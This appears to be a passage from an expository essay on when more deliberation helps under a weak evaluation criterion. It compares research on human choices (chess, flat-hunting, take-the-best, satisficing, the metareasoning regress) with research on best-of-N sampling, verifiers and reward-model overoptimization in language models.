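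People also take longer over close decisions outside chess. Chabris's *Selected Publications* describes an experiment in which people made 27 choices between rewards available at different times. One model explained 54 per cent of the variation in average decision time. In that model, people decide faster when one option is clearly better. This fits the finding by Russek and colleagues that chess players think longer when thinking is more useful.

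### Learning how much to think

If people can learn when thinking is worthwhile, they don't need a general rule about how much to think. The cognitive scientist Falk Lieder and his colleagues have studied this with a game in which players choose a route across a map of hidden rewards. Before setting off, players can click on a location to see its reward, but they lose points for each click. Each click is a visible step of planning, so the number of clicks shows how much they plan.

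In *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022), Ruiqi He, Yash Raj Jain and Lieder varied the cost and benefit of planning in this game, and people quickly adjusted how much they planned in response. Paul Krueger, Lieder and Tom Griffiths (2017) had earlier modelled how people learn how many steps to plan ahead, then used the model to design feedback that helped people learn this faster.

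These players had an unusually good criterion, because a click showed them a location's exact reward. They also learned within seconds how good each route had been. Larrick and Feiler say in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience produces expertise only when people get immediate, accurate feedback, which requires a predictable task. The renter gets so little feedback that she could easily spend too long on her choices all her life without noticing.

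### When a simple rule beats a fuller analysis

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed a rule called *take-the-best* in 1996. A person using it compares two options on the most important feature and chooses the better one, moving to the next most important feature only when the options tie. The person never weighs one feature against another. Take-the-best differs from take-the-first, described earlier, which concerns the order in which people think of options.

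Ignoring information can help when someone has to estimate the weights from little data. Suppose two things about a flat matter to the renter, quiet and light. They vary independently, by the same amount, and quiet matters twice as much, so

true value = 2 × quiet + 1 × light.

She doesn't know these weights, so she asks friends how much each feature matters and averages their answers. Each answer differs from her true weight by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5. She then uses the averages to choose between two flats.

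If her friends' answers give her the wrong weights, she will sometimes choose the wrong flat. We can draw the true weights and her estimated weights as two arrows, with quiet on one axis and light on the other. If the features follow bell curves and the angle between the arrows is θ degrees, her chance of choosing the better flat is

1 − θ/180.

Using quiet alone puts her arrow 26.6° from the true one, so she chooses correctly 85 per cent of the time without asking anyone. Counting both features equally puts it 18.4° away, which gives 90 per cent. If she asks n friends, the angle depends on their errors, and her average chance of choosing correctly is

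(2/π) ∫ Φ(√(n/5) · cos x) dx, for x from 0 to π/2,

where Φ is again the chance of falling below a point on the bell curve.

| Friends asked | Correct choices using the estimated weights |
|---|---|
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 100 | 94% |

She needs about 20 friends to do as well as using quiet alone, and about 35 to match equal weights. With five friends, the fuller analysis does worse than either simple rule, although it uses more information.

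Statisticians explain this by splitting the average squared error of an estimate into parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far a method would be off on average if she repeated it with many groups of friends. Variance is how much its answers would change between groups. Noise is the part that no method could predict. Using quiet alone has bias because it always ignores light, but it has no variance because it doesn't depend on her friends. The weights from her friends are right on average, but they vary a lot with only five friends.

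Take-the-best has done well on real data too. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested it on 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices and school drop-out rates. They fitted each method to half of the cases, then used it to predict which of two new cases ranked higher. Take-the-best was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every feature. On the cases used for fitting, regression was ahead by 77 per cent to 75. It had fitted some chance patterns in those cases that didn't recur in the new ones.

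The advantage disappears when there is enough data, as the table shows. It can also disappear if the renter doesn't know which feature matters most. If she relies on whichever feature gets the larger average weight from five friends, ignoring sign, she chooses correctly only 69 per cent of the time and would do better using both averages. In the 1999 tests, take-the-best had to learn the order of its features from the data and still won, probably because many of the features overlapped, which makes regression weights unstable. For the renter, using the top feature alone beats counting both equally only if quiet matters more than about 2.4 times as much as light.

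Using the data better can remove the advantage as well. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that take-the-best and equal weighting correspond to extreme forms of shrinkage, in which a prior assumption completely overrides some of what the data suggest. Ordinary regression has no shrinkage. In all their simulations, the best method used an intermediate amount. A calibrated renter could therefore ask her five friends and move only part of the way from equal weights towards their answers.

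People can learn which kind of rule suits a task if they get feedback. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto (2006) asked people which of two companies was more creditworthy and told them after each answer whether they were right. People came to use whichever strategy gave better answers more often, whether that was take-the-best or weighing all the features.

### Criterion and feedback

The quality of people's criteria and feedback may explain much of the disagreement between these experiments.

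| Task | Participants' criterion | Feedback on their choices | Effect of more thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Fairly strong, from practice | Results of many past games | Usually better moves |
| Maps with hidden rewards | Exact once they click | Points after each route | Depended on cost and benefit, which people learned |
| Cars and flats described once | Impressions from memory | None | No reliable difference from distraction |
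| Characters, paintings, jellybeans and flats rated twice | Personal taste | None | Less consistent ratings |

This explanation is an inference, because the tasks also differ in other ways. Chess players can look at the board while they think, but the students had to remember the cars. None of these experiments randomly assigned some people a better criterion and then varied how long everyone thought. Researchers could test the explanation by training two groups on the same task, giving only one group accurate feedback, and then varying both groups' thinking time.

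A good criterion doesn't guarantee that more deliberation will help, either. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) compares intuition with analysis in judging basketball and in telling real designer handbags from fakes. Intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the subject well. Both tasks are hard to break into parts, so an expert may have had a good criterion that she couldn't apply one feature at a time. A chess player can often check a first impression by working through the opponent's replies, but someone who senses that a handbag is fake may have no similar way to check.

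## Does more search improve language models' answers under an imperfect judge?

Researchers can run an experiment on language models that was missing from the studies of people. A model writes N separate answers to the same question, and a second program, the judge, scores them and picks one. The N answers are the option set, and the judge's score is the evaluation criterion. In maths and programming, an answer's true value is whether it is correct. Researchers can increase N without changing the judge, or replace the judge and keep the same answers.

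This procedure is called *best-of-N*. The judge may be a *verifier*, which checks whether an answer is correct, for instance by running a program on test cases. Or it may be a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers they would prefer. Researchers can adjust how strict a verifier is. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), for example, compares one that accepts every program, three artificial ones that reject about 25, 50 and 75 per cent of wrong programs, and three that use real software tests.

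In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) splits the chance of success into two factors. The first, *coverage*, is the chance that at least one of the N answers is right. The second is the chance that the judge then picks a right one. These match the two parts of the renter's shortfall, the flat she never saw and her wrong choice among those she did. Coverage can be much higher than success. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers competition maths problems many times, coverage reaches 98 per cent, but taking its most common answer succeeds only about 43 per cent of the time.

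### When the score rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they treated a large reward model's score as an answer's true value. They trained smaller judges on the large model's preferences, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A language model then wrote N answers, a small judge picked one, and the large model scored it.

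As N grew, the small judge's score for the winning answer kept rising, but true value rose and then fell. Taking the average unselected answer as zero, they found that

true value = d(α − βd), where d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N).

Here log is the natural logarithm, and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model usually writes. The constant α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly further selection reduces it later. Quality peaks when d = α/(2β). The next table applies the formula to a hypothetical judge whose best N is 100.

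| Answers | d | Share of the greatest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.18 | 86% |
| 100 | 1.90 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 92% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 56% |

With this judge, ten answers bring most of the benefit. Past the peak, quality falls slowly, and the model would have to write about five million answers before the judge's top choice was no better than a single unselected answer. Training a model on the judge's scores can move it much further from its usual answers than only selecting among them does.

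Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then successfully tested it on up to 60,000. Larger judges led to better answers, and β fell smoothly as judges grew. If α stays the same, halving β doubles both the greatest possible gain and the d at which it occurs. If a judge worked best with 10 answers, halving its β would raise that number to about 740, so improving the criterion also makes it worth considering more options.

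A larger answering model, by contrast, gained less from selection, and its quality peaked at almost the same d. The judge's training data also mattered. Judges of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, though, that the experiment didn't yield an explicit law for the amount of data.

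Independent errors that follow a bell curve can't explain the fall, because with such errors a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which a measure fails outside its usual range. For example, a judge may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. But the study's "true value" was itself a model's score, and its models are small by current standards, so the formula is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for where today's systems peak.

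### A ceiling on success

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied verifiers that only accept or reject answers. Their models wrote programs for standard coding problems and kept trying until one passed a short set of tests. A much longer set then showed whether that program worked. One problem asked for a program that picks out the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the short tests because they contained only whole numbers.

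A wrong answer that passes is a *false positive*. More attempts can't make the verifier any better at rejecting them, so false positives put a ceiling on success. Iyengar gives an exact formula. If a is the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all, then

success = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ].

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one answer passes, and a/s is the share of passing answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20 per cent of the time, and the verifier accepts 90 per cent of correct answers.

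| Answers | At least one is right | Success if 10% of wrong answers pass | Success if 1% of wrong answers pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% | 62% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 84% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 69% | 96% |

With the weaker verifier, a is 0.18 and s is 0.26, so success cannot exceed 69 per cent. The better verifier adds only 8 points with five answers but about 27 with a hundred.

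When the model gives only one answer, using either verifier does slightly worse than using none, because the verifiers reject some right answers and the model can't try again. Iyengar found the same thing in a set of real software bugs, where the share a program fixed in one attempt fell from 32.5 per cent to 25.1 per cent when a verifier had to approve the fix.

Search with an imperfect judge can reach only a lower maximum accuracy on harder questions. If the model is right only 2 per cent of the time and the judge passes 10 per cent of wrong answers, a hundred attempts will include a right answer 87 per cent of the time, but the system will submit a right one only 16 per cent of the time. Difficulty also limits how often the attempts include a right answer at all. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 27 per cent of competition maths problems on an average attempt. If the problems were all equally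 hard for it, it would solve 96 per cent of them at least once in ten attempts, but it solves only 61 per cent, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

A weak model may therefore be unable to match a strong one, however many attempts it makes. In the table, a model that was right 75 per cent of the time on its first attempt would beat unlimited attempts checked by the weaker verifier. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o by making repeated attempts. The weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often than those of stronger models.

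Iyengar's results appear to show the opposite. On one of the same sets of problems, 31 per cent of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the short tests, compared with only 1.5 per cent of those by Vicuna-7B, a weak model. Both findings can be true because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs, but its mistakes are harder to catch. A verifier that works well for one model may therefore work badly for a stronger one.

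### When a wrong answer is worse than none

In the table, more attempts never reduce success. But they can make the overall result worse if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as when a company installs software with a hidden bug. Stroebl and colleagues gave each right answer a reward of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong answer that passed the check, and counted zero if no answer passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

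This happens because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each attempt has an 80 per cent chance of being right on an easy question and a 2 per cent chance on a hard one. The verifier accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. The average score per question is 0.31 with one attempt, 0.37 with up to two, 0.23 with up to ten and 0.13 with up to a hundred. After two attempts, the verifier has accepted an answer to most of the easy questions. Further attempts go mainly to hard questions, where about 84 per cent of accepted answers are wrong.

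The best number of attempts varied between models and depends heavily on the penalty, which Stroebl and colleagues assumed rather than measured. When the penalty was low, some models could use many more attempts. The problem disappears with a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer, such as a program that checks formal mathematical proofs.

### Why early gains don't predict later ones

Many judges give a score instead of a pass or fail, so users can choose the minimum score to accept. A higher minimum rejects more wrong answers but also more right ones. The judge's *ROC curve* plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at every minimum score. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for a given question, the accuracy of best-of-N depends only on this curve and on how often a single answer from the model is right.

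If the model is right with probability π, its accuracy with two answers is

π² + 2π(1 − π)A,

where A is the area under the curve, which equals the chance that the judge scores a right answer above a wrong one. With very many answers, accuracy usually approaches

mπ/(mπ + 1 − π),

where m is the slope at the start of the curve. This is how many times more likely a right answer is than a wrong one to get one of the very highest scores.

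The two formulas depend on different parts of the curve. Suppose the model is right 20 per cent of the time and two judges both have an A of 0.8. With two answers to choose from, either judge raises accuracy to 29.6 per cent, so a developer who tested only this case would see no difference between them. But if m is 10 for the first judge and ¼ for the second, accuracy approaches 71 per cent with the first and 6 per cent with the second as the number of answers grows.

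Dorner and colleagues found a milder case in practice. They had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer school maths problems and used two larger Qwen3 models as judges. The judges did equally well when there were few answers to choose from, but one did clearly better than the other when there were more.

They also proved that, when answers are either right or wrong, best-of-N can get worse with more answers only if the ROC curve is non-concave somewhere, meaning that some answers are less likely to be right than others with lower scores. The renter faced this problem when flats that scored 4 were worse on average than flats that scored 1.8. If a higher score always means a better chance of being right, accuracy levels off but doesn't fall.

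### Limiting how far the judge can pull

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well any method could do with an imperfect reward model. Their measure of error, ε, is the judge's typical error on the answers the model usually writes. They also measure how rare the ideal answer is. If the model writes it once in C attempts, then in the worst case every method falls short of it by at least

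¼ × ε × √C.

If an answer's true value can range from 0 to 1, the judge's typical error is 0.1, and the model writes the ideal answer once in a hundred attempts, no method can guarantee a shortfall from the ideal of less than 0.25. More computation can't remove this limit, because the judge may be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail on rare ones.

With a well-chosen N, best-of-N can come close to the best achievable result under favourable conditions, but Huang and colleagues proved that its results can get worse once N passes a threshold. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, favours high-scoring answers but penalises those that stray too far from what the model usually writes. Like quantilization, it limits how much one extreme score can affect the choice. It guarantees that performance won't deteriorate as N grows, but not that it will keep improving.

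Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school maths problems with an open-source reward model. As N increased, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, while that of their method didn't fall. The user still has to choose how strong to make the penalty, and too strong a penalty would lose the benefit of a good judge.

### More answers or a better judge?

A developer with a fixed computing budget can also use some of it to judge each answer more carefully. Iyengar tested this with eight language models as judges, comparing one randomly chosen judgement per answer with a majority vote of nine.

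Extra judgements help with random errors but not with errors the judges share. On a set of competition maths problems, they did not help, because they raised the share of right answers accepted from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent but also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting could not correct those mistakes. On difficult science questions, the judges' disagreements were more useful, and nine judgements raised success by 4.8 points when there were 64 answers to choose from.

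When one judgement took as much of the budget as writing one answer, neither always using nine judgements nor always using one matched the best division between answers and judgements. Always using nine fell short by 1.7 points on the maths problems and 3.8 on the science questions, and always using one fell short by 0.1 and 2.6.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scores, repeated evaluation and splitting the criterion into parts also improve a judge, and that the better judgements lead to better choices among a model's attempts at long tasks. Splitting the criterion is similar to making a longer list of objectives, as Keeney recommends.

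Some systems judge unfinished answers and use the scores to steer the model as it writes, much as tree search scores positions along the way. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* warns that seemingly harmless errors in such a judge can build up as the model writes and make the answer fail completely.

### Longer reasoning by one model

Many recent models can also "think" before they answer by writing out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words long. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes this from writing many independent answers, which it calls parallel scaling. Longer reasoning is a less direct test of whether more search helps under a weak criterion, because it can mix considering more options with following consequences further and checking work, and researchers can't easily vary one of these without the others.

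Longer reasoning often helps, but only up to a point. *s1* (2025) tested several ways of making a model reason for longer and found that the gains eventually flattened out or the method stopped working. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer. The tasks were designed to produce this result, so they don't show how often it happens.

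Several studies compare models with more and less thinking on tasks that weren't built to make thinking fail. *Thinking in Structures* (2026) tests spatial reasoning about images, *PerSo* (2026) tests judgements about people in conversations where one person tries to persuade another, and *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual letters.

| Source | Model | Task | Less or no thinking | More thinking |
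|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thinking in Structures* | Gemini-3-Pro | Spatial reasoning | 27.1% | 29.5% |
| *PerSo* | Qwen-3.5 (397B) | Judging beliefs | 80.5% | 79.0% |
| *PerSo* | Qwen-3.5 (35B) | Judging intentions | 73.75% | 66.5% |
| *SyntaxBench* | Qwen3.6-27B | Letters, after one example | 89.9% | 81.9% |

The effect of more thinking seems to depend on what the task requires. On another kind of judgement in *PerSo*, thinking raised the largest model's accuracy from 41 to 48.75 per cent, and the paper suggests that thinking helps most when the text is ambiguous. In *Thinking in Structures*, longer reasoning could make results worse when the model had misread the image, because it then reasoned at length about the wrong shape. This is like thinking through more of the consequences of choosing a flat while being mistaken about where it is.

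*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (June 2026) examines how well models follow instructions. Turning on thinking in Qwen3 models changed their overall success only slightly, but it changed which instructions they followed. They got better at instructions that required planning, such as counting or coordinating across the whole answer, and worse at those that required an exact local form. Hunyuan models showed the same split. The models often discussed the planning rules in their thinking, but this hardly predicted whether their final answers would follow them.

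*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examines why thinking sometimes helps. Thinking models did better on four of six sets of problems, either because they made fewer errors or because they recovered from more of them. On some tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, they recovered from errors two to three times as often as ordinary models. On LogiQA2, which mostly rewards recognising patterns, the ordinary models did better and recovered more often. Thinking and ordinary models may differ in their training as well as in how long they reason, so comparisons like this can't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

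### Many short attempts or one long one

For language models, the closest parallel to the dispute between breadth and depth is the choice between several short attempts and one long one. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues compared having a model revise one answer repeatedly with having it write separate answers. Revision worked best on easier maths questions, while a mixture of the two did better on harder ones. This may be because a first attempt at a hard question is more likely to start from the wrong approach, which the model may not abandon when it revises.

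Michael Hassid and colleagues (2025) had reasoning models answer the same question many times and found that the shortest attempt was up to 34.5 per cent more accurate than the longest. As with the slow moves of chess players, an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that cutting a long attempt short would improve it. The difference is still useful for choosing among attempts. Hassid and colleagues proposed starting several at once, stopping when the first few finish, and taking the most common answer among those.

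## Can a deliberator know how weak its criterion is?

Researchers who test language models can measure how often a judge goes wrong because they already know the right answers. The renter can't check her scores this way, since she is using them to find the right answers.

Much of the disagreement about weak criteria stems from this difference. Those who would limit her search argue that unreliable scores do harm when she takes them at face value. Their opponents reply that she can discount the scores and keep searching. But to discount them by the right amount, she has to know how unreliable they are.

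### How accurate the estimate has to be

In the earlier example, the renter visited ten flats and scored them with an error of 0.5. She then added ten that she knew only from their listings and scored those with an error of 5. Suppose she has to guess the size of the second error. The table shows what her choice from all twenty is worth.

| Error she assumes for the listings | Value she expects | Value she gets |
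|---|---|---|
| None (she takes all scores at face value) | about 8 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 1.32 |
| 5 (correct) | 1.38 | 1.38 |

A guess of 3 is much too low, but she loses almost nothing by it. Too much caution also does limited harm here, because she has ten well-scored flats to fall back on, though deliberators don't always have such a fallback. If the true error were 1 and she assumed 5, she would get 1.38 instead of 1.52.

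If every score is equally unreliable, she doesn't need the figure to rank the flats, because discounting leaves them in the same order.

### Where an estimate could come from

Someone choosing a flat can test her criterion most easily by scoring the same flats again a week later. If her errors on the two occasions are independent, the differences between her first and second scores will have a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of the error in a single score. But this test detects only random error. If she left out traffic noise both times, the test won't reveal it, and her criterion will seem more reliable than it is.

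A track record would reveal that kind of mistake too, because it compares scores with what happened afterwards, but it is difficult to get enough cases. Suppose the renter has ten friends score their flats as they looked before they moved in, and finds a correlation of 0.5 with how glad they are now. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.19 to 0.86, so her criterion could be excellent, or it could tend to favour worse flats. With a hundred friends and the same correlation, the interval would narrow to between 0.34 and 0.63. Her own past moves help even less, since there are few of them and she lived only in flats that had scored well.

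She could also use base rates. If flats differ in true value with a standard deviation of 1 and her scores have a standard deviation of 3.2, the rest of the variation must be error, with a standard deviation of about 3. But this works only if she is right about how much flats differ. If she thinks the standard deviation of their true values is 2, she will keep two-fifths of each score when she should keep a tenth, and expect the best of ten flats to be worth 1.9 when it is worth 0.5. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that people who know little about a class of options generally assume too wide a spread, so some disappointment remains even after they adjust. Treating the spread as uncertain reduces the disappointment but doesn't eliminate it.

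### The objection that the figures are invented

In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Christian Smith argues that the standard remedy for the optimizer's curse often depends on information nobody has. Smith was an analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell for about two and a half years, and for most of that time he was the point person on its main cost-effectiveness analyses.

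GiveWell (2011) had itself recommended a version of that remedy. It warned donors against relying on explicit formulas full of guesses, and argued that any such estimate needs adjusting with a "Bayesian prior", which is what one would expect from that kind of option before seeing the estimate. Christian Smith accepts that this may work very well for an organization with many past estimates and precise measurements of how those projects turned out. But most charitable programmes have no such measurements, and some causes are so new that nobody could have collected any.

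People then make up a prior. When Smith forces himself to estimate the chance that someone will develop a working computer emulation of a whole brain in his lifetime, he thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and compromises on 1 in 1,000. He calls such figures "hazy probabilities" and objects to treating them like the odds of a coin toss. Assuming that every outcome is equally likely doesn't solve the problem either, because in his view ignorance isn't a probability distribution.

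The term in his title comes from David Chapman's *Wrong-way reductions*, on his website Meaningness, which describes people replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder or even impossible. The advice to discount each option by its known unreliability may do the same, since the renter could find it harder to work out how unreliable her scores are than to choose a flat.

She can easily repeat Smith's experience with the emulations, because her choice depends on an error size she has more or less made up. Suppose a flat she hasn't visited scores 10, and the best one she has visited is worth 1.38 after adjustment. If she guesses that scores from photographs have an error of 2, the new flat is worth 2 after adjustment and she should take it. If she then decides the error could be 10, it is worth 0.1, and if she compromises on 5, it is worth 0.4. In both cases she should take the flat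 she has visited.

### What the objection leaves standing

The renter can't avoid the question by refusing to estimate the error. The new flat is the better choice only if the error is below 2.5, so whichever flat she chooses, she acts as if she knew which side of 2.5 the error is on. This also makes her task easier, because she doesn't need to decide whether the error is 5 or 10, only whether photographs are informative enough to keep it below 2.5. She may have good reason to think they aren't.

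Smith thinks people can act under uncertainty without first turning it into a probability. He suggests distrusting models outside the range where they have been tested, looking for options that seem good under several models, and funding projects whose results will show whether the model was right. *The best cause will disappoint you* describes a related method, cluster thinking, which considers several rough perspectives separately and weighs their conclusions by how certain each one is. The renter, for example, might weigh her score alongside what her friends regretted and how quickly tenants leave each building.

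But she can use several models without giving up probabilities, and doing so can supply the missing estimate. Suppose she scores every flat by two methods whose errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 3. The gaps between the two scores will have a standard deviation of about 4.2, and she can calculate the error from that instead of guessing it. Averaging the two scores also raises the expected value of the best of ten flats from 0.49 to 0.66. However, if both methods ignore noise, they will give the main-road flat similar scores that are both wrong.

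GiveWell returned to the subject in December 2023, after other critics had raised the optimizer's curse. Noah Haber had recommended calculating a range for each programme's cost-effectiveness and ranking programmes by a low point in that range, such as the 20th percentile. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell replied that this would correct for the same problem twice, because it already adjusts the figures that go into its models. For example, one study found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their income as adults by 10 per cent a year. GiveWell counts only 13 per cent of that effect, because nobody has replicated the result and it seems implausibly large. It takes the evidence for a seasonal malaria drug more or less at face value, because several well-conducted trials point the same way.

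GiveWell prefers to adjust the inputs because its staff find it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than to judge a final cost-effectiveness figure. The renter could do the same, since she may not know how far to discount a total score of 10 but can guess that an advertised five-minute walk to the tram takes eight.

This answers part of Smith's objection, but GiveWell concedes the rest. It can't tell whether its adjustments bring it closer to the truth, because it typically never observes the true values. The adjustments also don't help if it has built the wrong kind of model. In one case it found that it hadn't been sceptical enough. Data on mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide had driven much of the difference between countries in its estimates for bed nets, and those data were probably mostly noise.

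Smith is right that there is no general method for finding out how weak a criterion is. But the table above suggests that a rough estimate can prevent most of the damage if the deliberator knows which scores are much worse than the others. Smith's objection is strongest when the deliberator doesn't know even that. The deliberator then has more reason to use a method that limits the harm without an estimate, such as considering fewer options or choosing at random from the top-scoring ones.

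### Deciding how long to decide

The renter could spend part of her evening estimating how weak her score is. But she would then have to decide how long to spend on that, and she could spend time on that decision too.

Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, writes the sequence as P, F(P), F²(P) and so on. P is the original problem, which for the renter is choosing a flat. F(P) adds the problem of how much effort to spend on P, and F²(P) adds the problem of how much effort to spend on deciding that. Each new problem takes effort that the previous one didn't account for, so the sequence never ends. Economists had seldom discussed this *regress*, and Conlisk found only three papers that did so in any detail, including *Deciding How to Decide* by the philosopher Holly Smith (1991). Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, uses the regress to question whether choosing the best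 option is always rational.

In Conlisk's example, a person starts with a free rule of thumb. Effort T moves her choice, with some random variation, towards the perfect one, and each unit of effort takes away C. She solves F(P) by choosing the T that maximizes

expected pay-off after effort T − C × T.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give F(P) a different form. A person starts with a habitual probability of choosing each option. Thinking multiplies the probability of an option with score U by e^(βU), and the results are scaled to add up to 1. She follows habit when β is zero and becomes almost certain to choose the highest-scoring option as β grows. If she was equally likely to choose either of two flats, scored 5 and 4, a β of 1 gives her a 73 per cent chance of choosing the first. The model shows what she would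 do with a given capacity for thought, represented by β, but someone still has to set that value.

Conlisk advises economists to stop at F(P) in practice, since F²(P) seems too convoluted to be useful. But he acknowledges that if someone can't solve P perfectly, it is odd to assume that she can solve F(P), which is often more complicated.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that the assumption is at least consistent. His example is a choice between $100 and a prize that is worth nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The chooser has all the information he needs, but he doesn't know what it implies. Besides choosing right away, he could try to work out whether the number is prime, or buy a book of methods for doing so. He may also be unsure how good those options are, which gives him further options for finding out.

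Lipman proves that a theorist who keeps adding options in this way eventually reaches a set that another round would leave unchanged. In general, this requires continuing beyond an ordinary infinite sequence. The finished set describes all the chooser's options as he sees them, including every way of improving his view. He picks whichever seems best, without going through the sequence himself. Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, takes a similar approach to people who are unsure which decision theory to follow and how to choose between them.

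Lipman's proof removes a logical obstacle, but it doesn't help the renter in practice, because he allows that the chooser's perceptions may be completely wrong. A renter who is sure that her score is excellent, and therefore spends no time checking it, fits his model.

### Planning one's thinking can be harder than thinking

Even someone who knew exactly what each hour of thought would achieve might struggle to allocate the hours. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* describes a newspaper company that delivers in three cities. The company receives its orders by midnight and needs routes for its vans by 5 a.m. A computer can improve the routes for only one city at a time, and the company knows how much money each further hour of computing would save.

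With five hours, the company can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 units by spending all of them on the third. So it has to make a new plan for six hours rather than add an hour to the best five-hour plan.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this kind of problem is *NP-complete*, which means that nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof uses problems in which the first few hours achieve nothing but later ones help. If each hour always achieved less than the one before, the company could solve the problem quickly by giving each hour to whichever city gained most from it.

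Choosing which option to check is also hard when the results are uncertain. In another of their examples, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper, or not dig at all, and has time to test only two of the three sites. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should then test for gold, because copper is worth less than the silver it has found. If it finds no silver, it should test for copper. With many options, finding the best first test is NP-hard, even if each option needs only one test and can only be worth −1, 0 or 1.

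These results concern the hardest cases. The renter has one evening and a few things to do, so she could write down every sensible plan. Each additional listing she reads also helps her less than the last. But crossing the city to visit a flat is worth nothing until she gets there, and an hour reading a tenancy handbook may be worth nothing until she reaches the clause that applies to her.

People avoid most of this difficulty by following rules they have learned. The regress arises only if a person must justify each rule by further deliberation before using it. Someone who has learned from experience to stop after ten listings can just stop, and the rule is good if it works well, even if she has never thought about it. Conlisk also concludes that something other than optimization, such as learning or adaptation, has to end the regress. A commenter on jimrandomh's post says that people usually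 cut the regress short and do what feels best, and that this is fine if they occasionally check that they are stopping at sensible points.

A learned rule for how much to think can still be a bad one. Conlisk notes that experience leads people to the right amount of thought only under delicate conditions: they must face a series of similar problems, the best amount must stay the same, and they must learn from them. The players who planned routes across a map of hidden rewards met these conditions well, but someone who rents a flat every few years does not.

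### Three rules for stopping

Simon's rule, satisficing, was to take the first option that meets a set standard. He also let a person raise the standard if she easily finds options that meet it, and lower it if she keeps failing. The renter might start by looking for a flat with four points. If the first three listings all have four, she raises her standard to five, and if none of the first twenty has four, she lowers it to three. Unlike someone following Weitzman's rule for opening boxes, she doesn't need to know in advance how good the city's flats are.

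She does need scores that track true value, because she adjusts her standard to the scores. Suppose her scores have an error of 3, on the scale where flats differ by 1. If she takes the first flat that scores at least 1, she reads 2.7 listings on average and gets a flat worth 0.32. If high scores come easily and she raises the standard to 4, she reads 9.7 listings and gets a flat worth 0.55. If each listing she reads subtracts 0.1 from her result, as before, the extra reading subtracts 0.7 and the better flat adds only 0.23. Systematic errors can be worse. If her scores overrate cheap, bright flats on the main road, those flats meet her standard easily, so she raises it, and the higher standard favours the main road even more.

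Another rule is to stop when one's view has become stable, whether or not one feels confident. Equally confident estimates can differ in stability. Someone may give a 50 per cent chance both to heads on the next coin toss and to rain tomorrow, but a weather forecast could easily change the estimate for rain, while more thought is unlikely to change the estimate for heads. A person who waits until she is 90 per cent sure may wait for ever if the question can't be answered with that much certainty.

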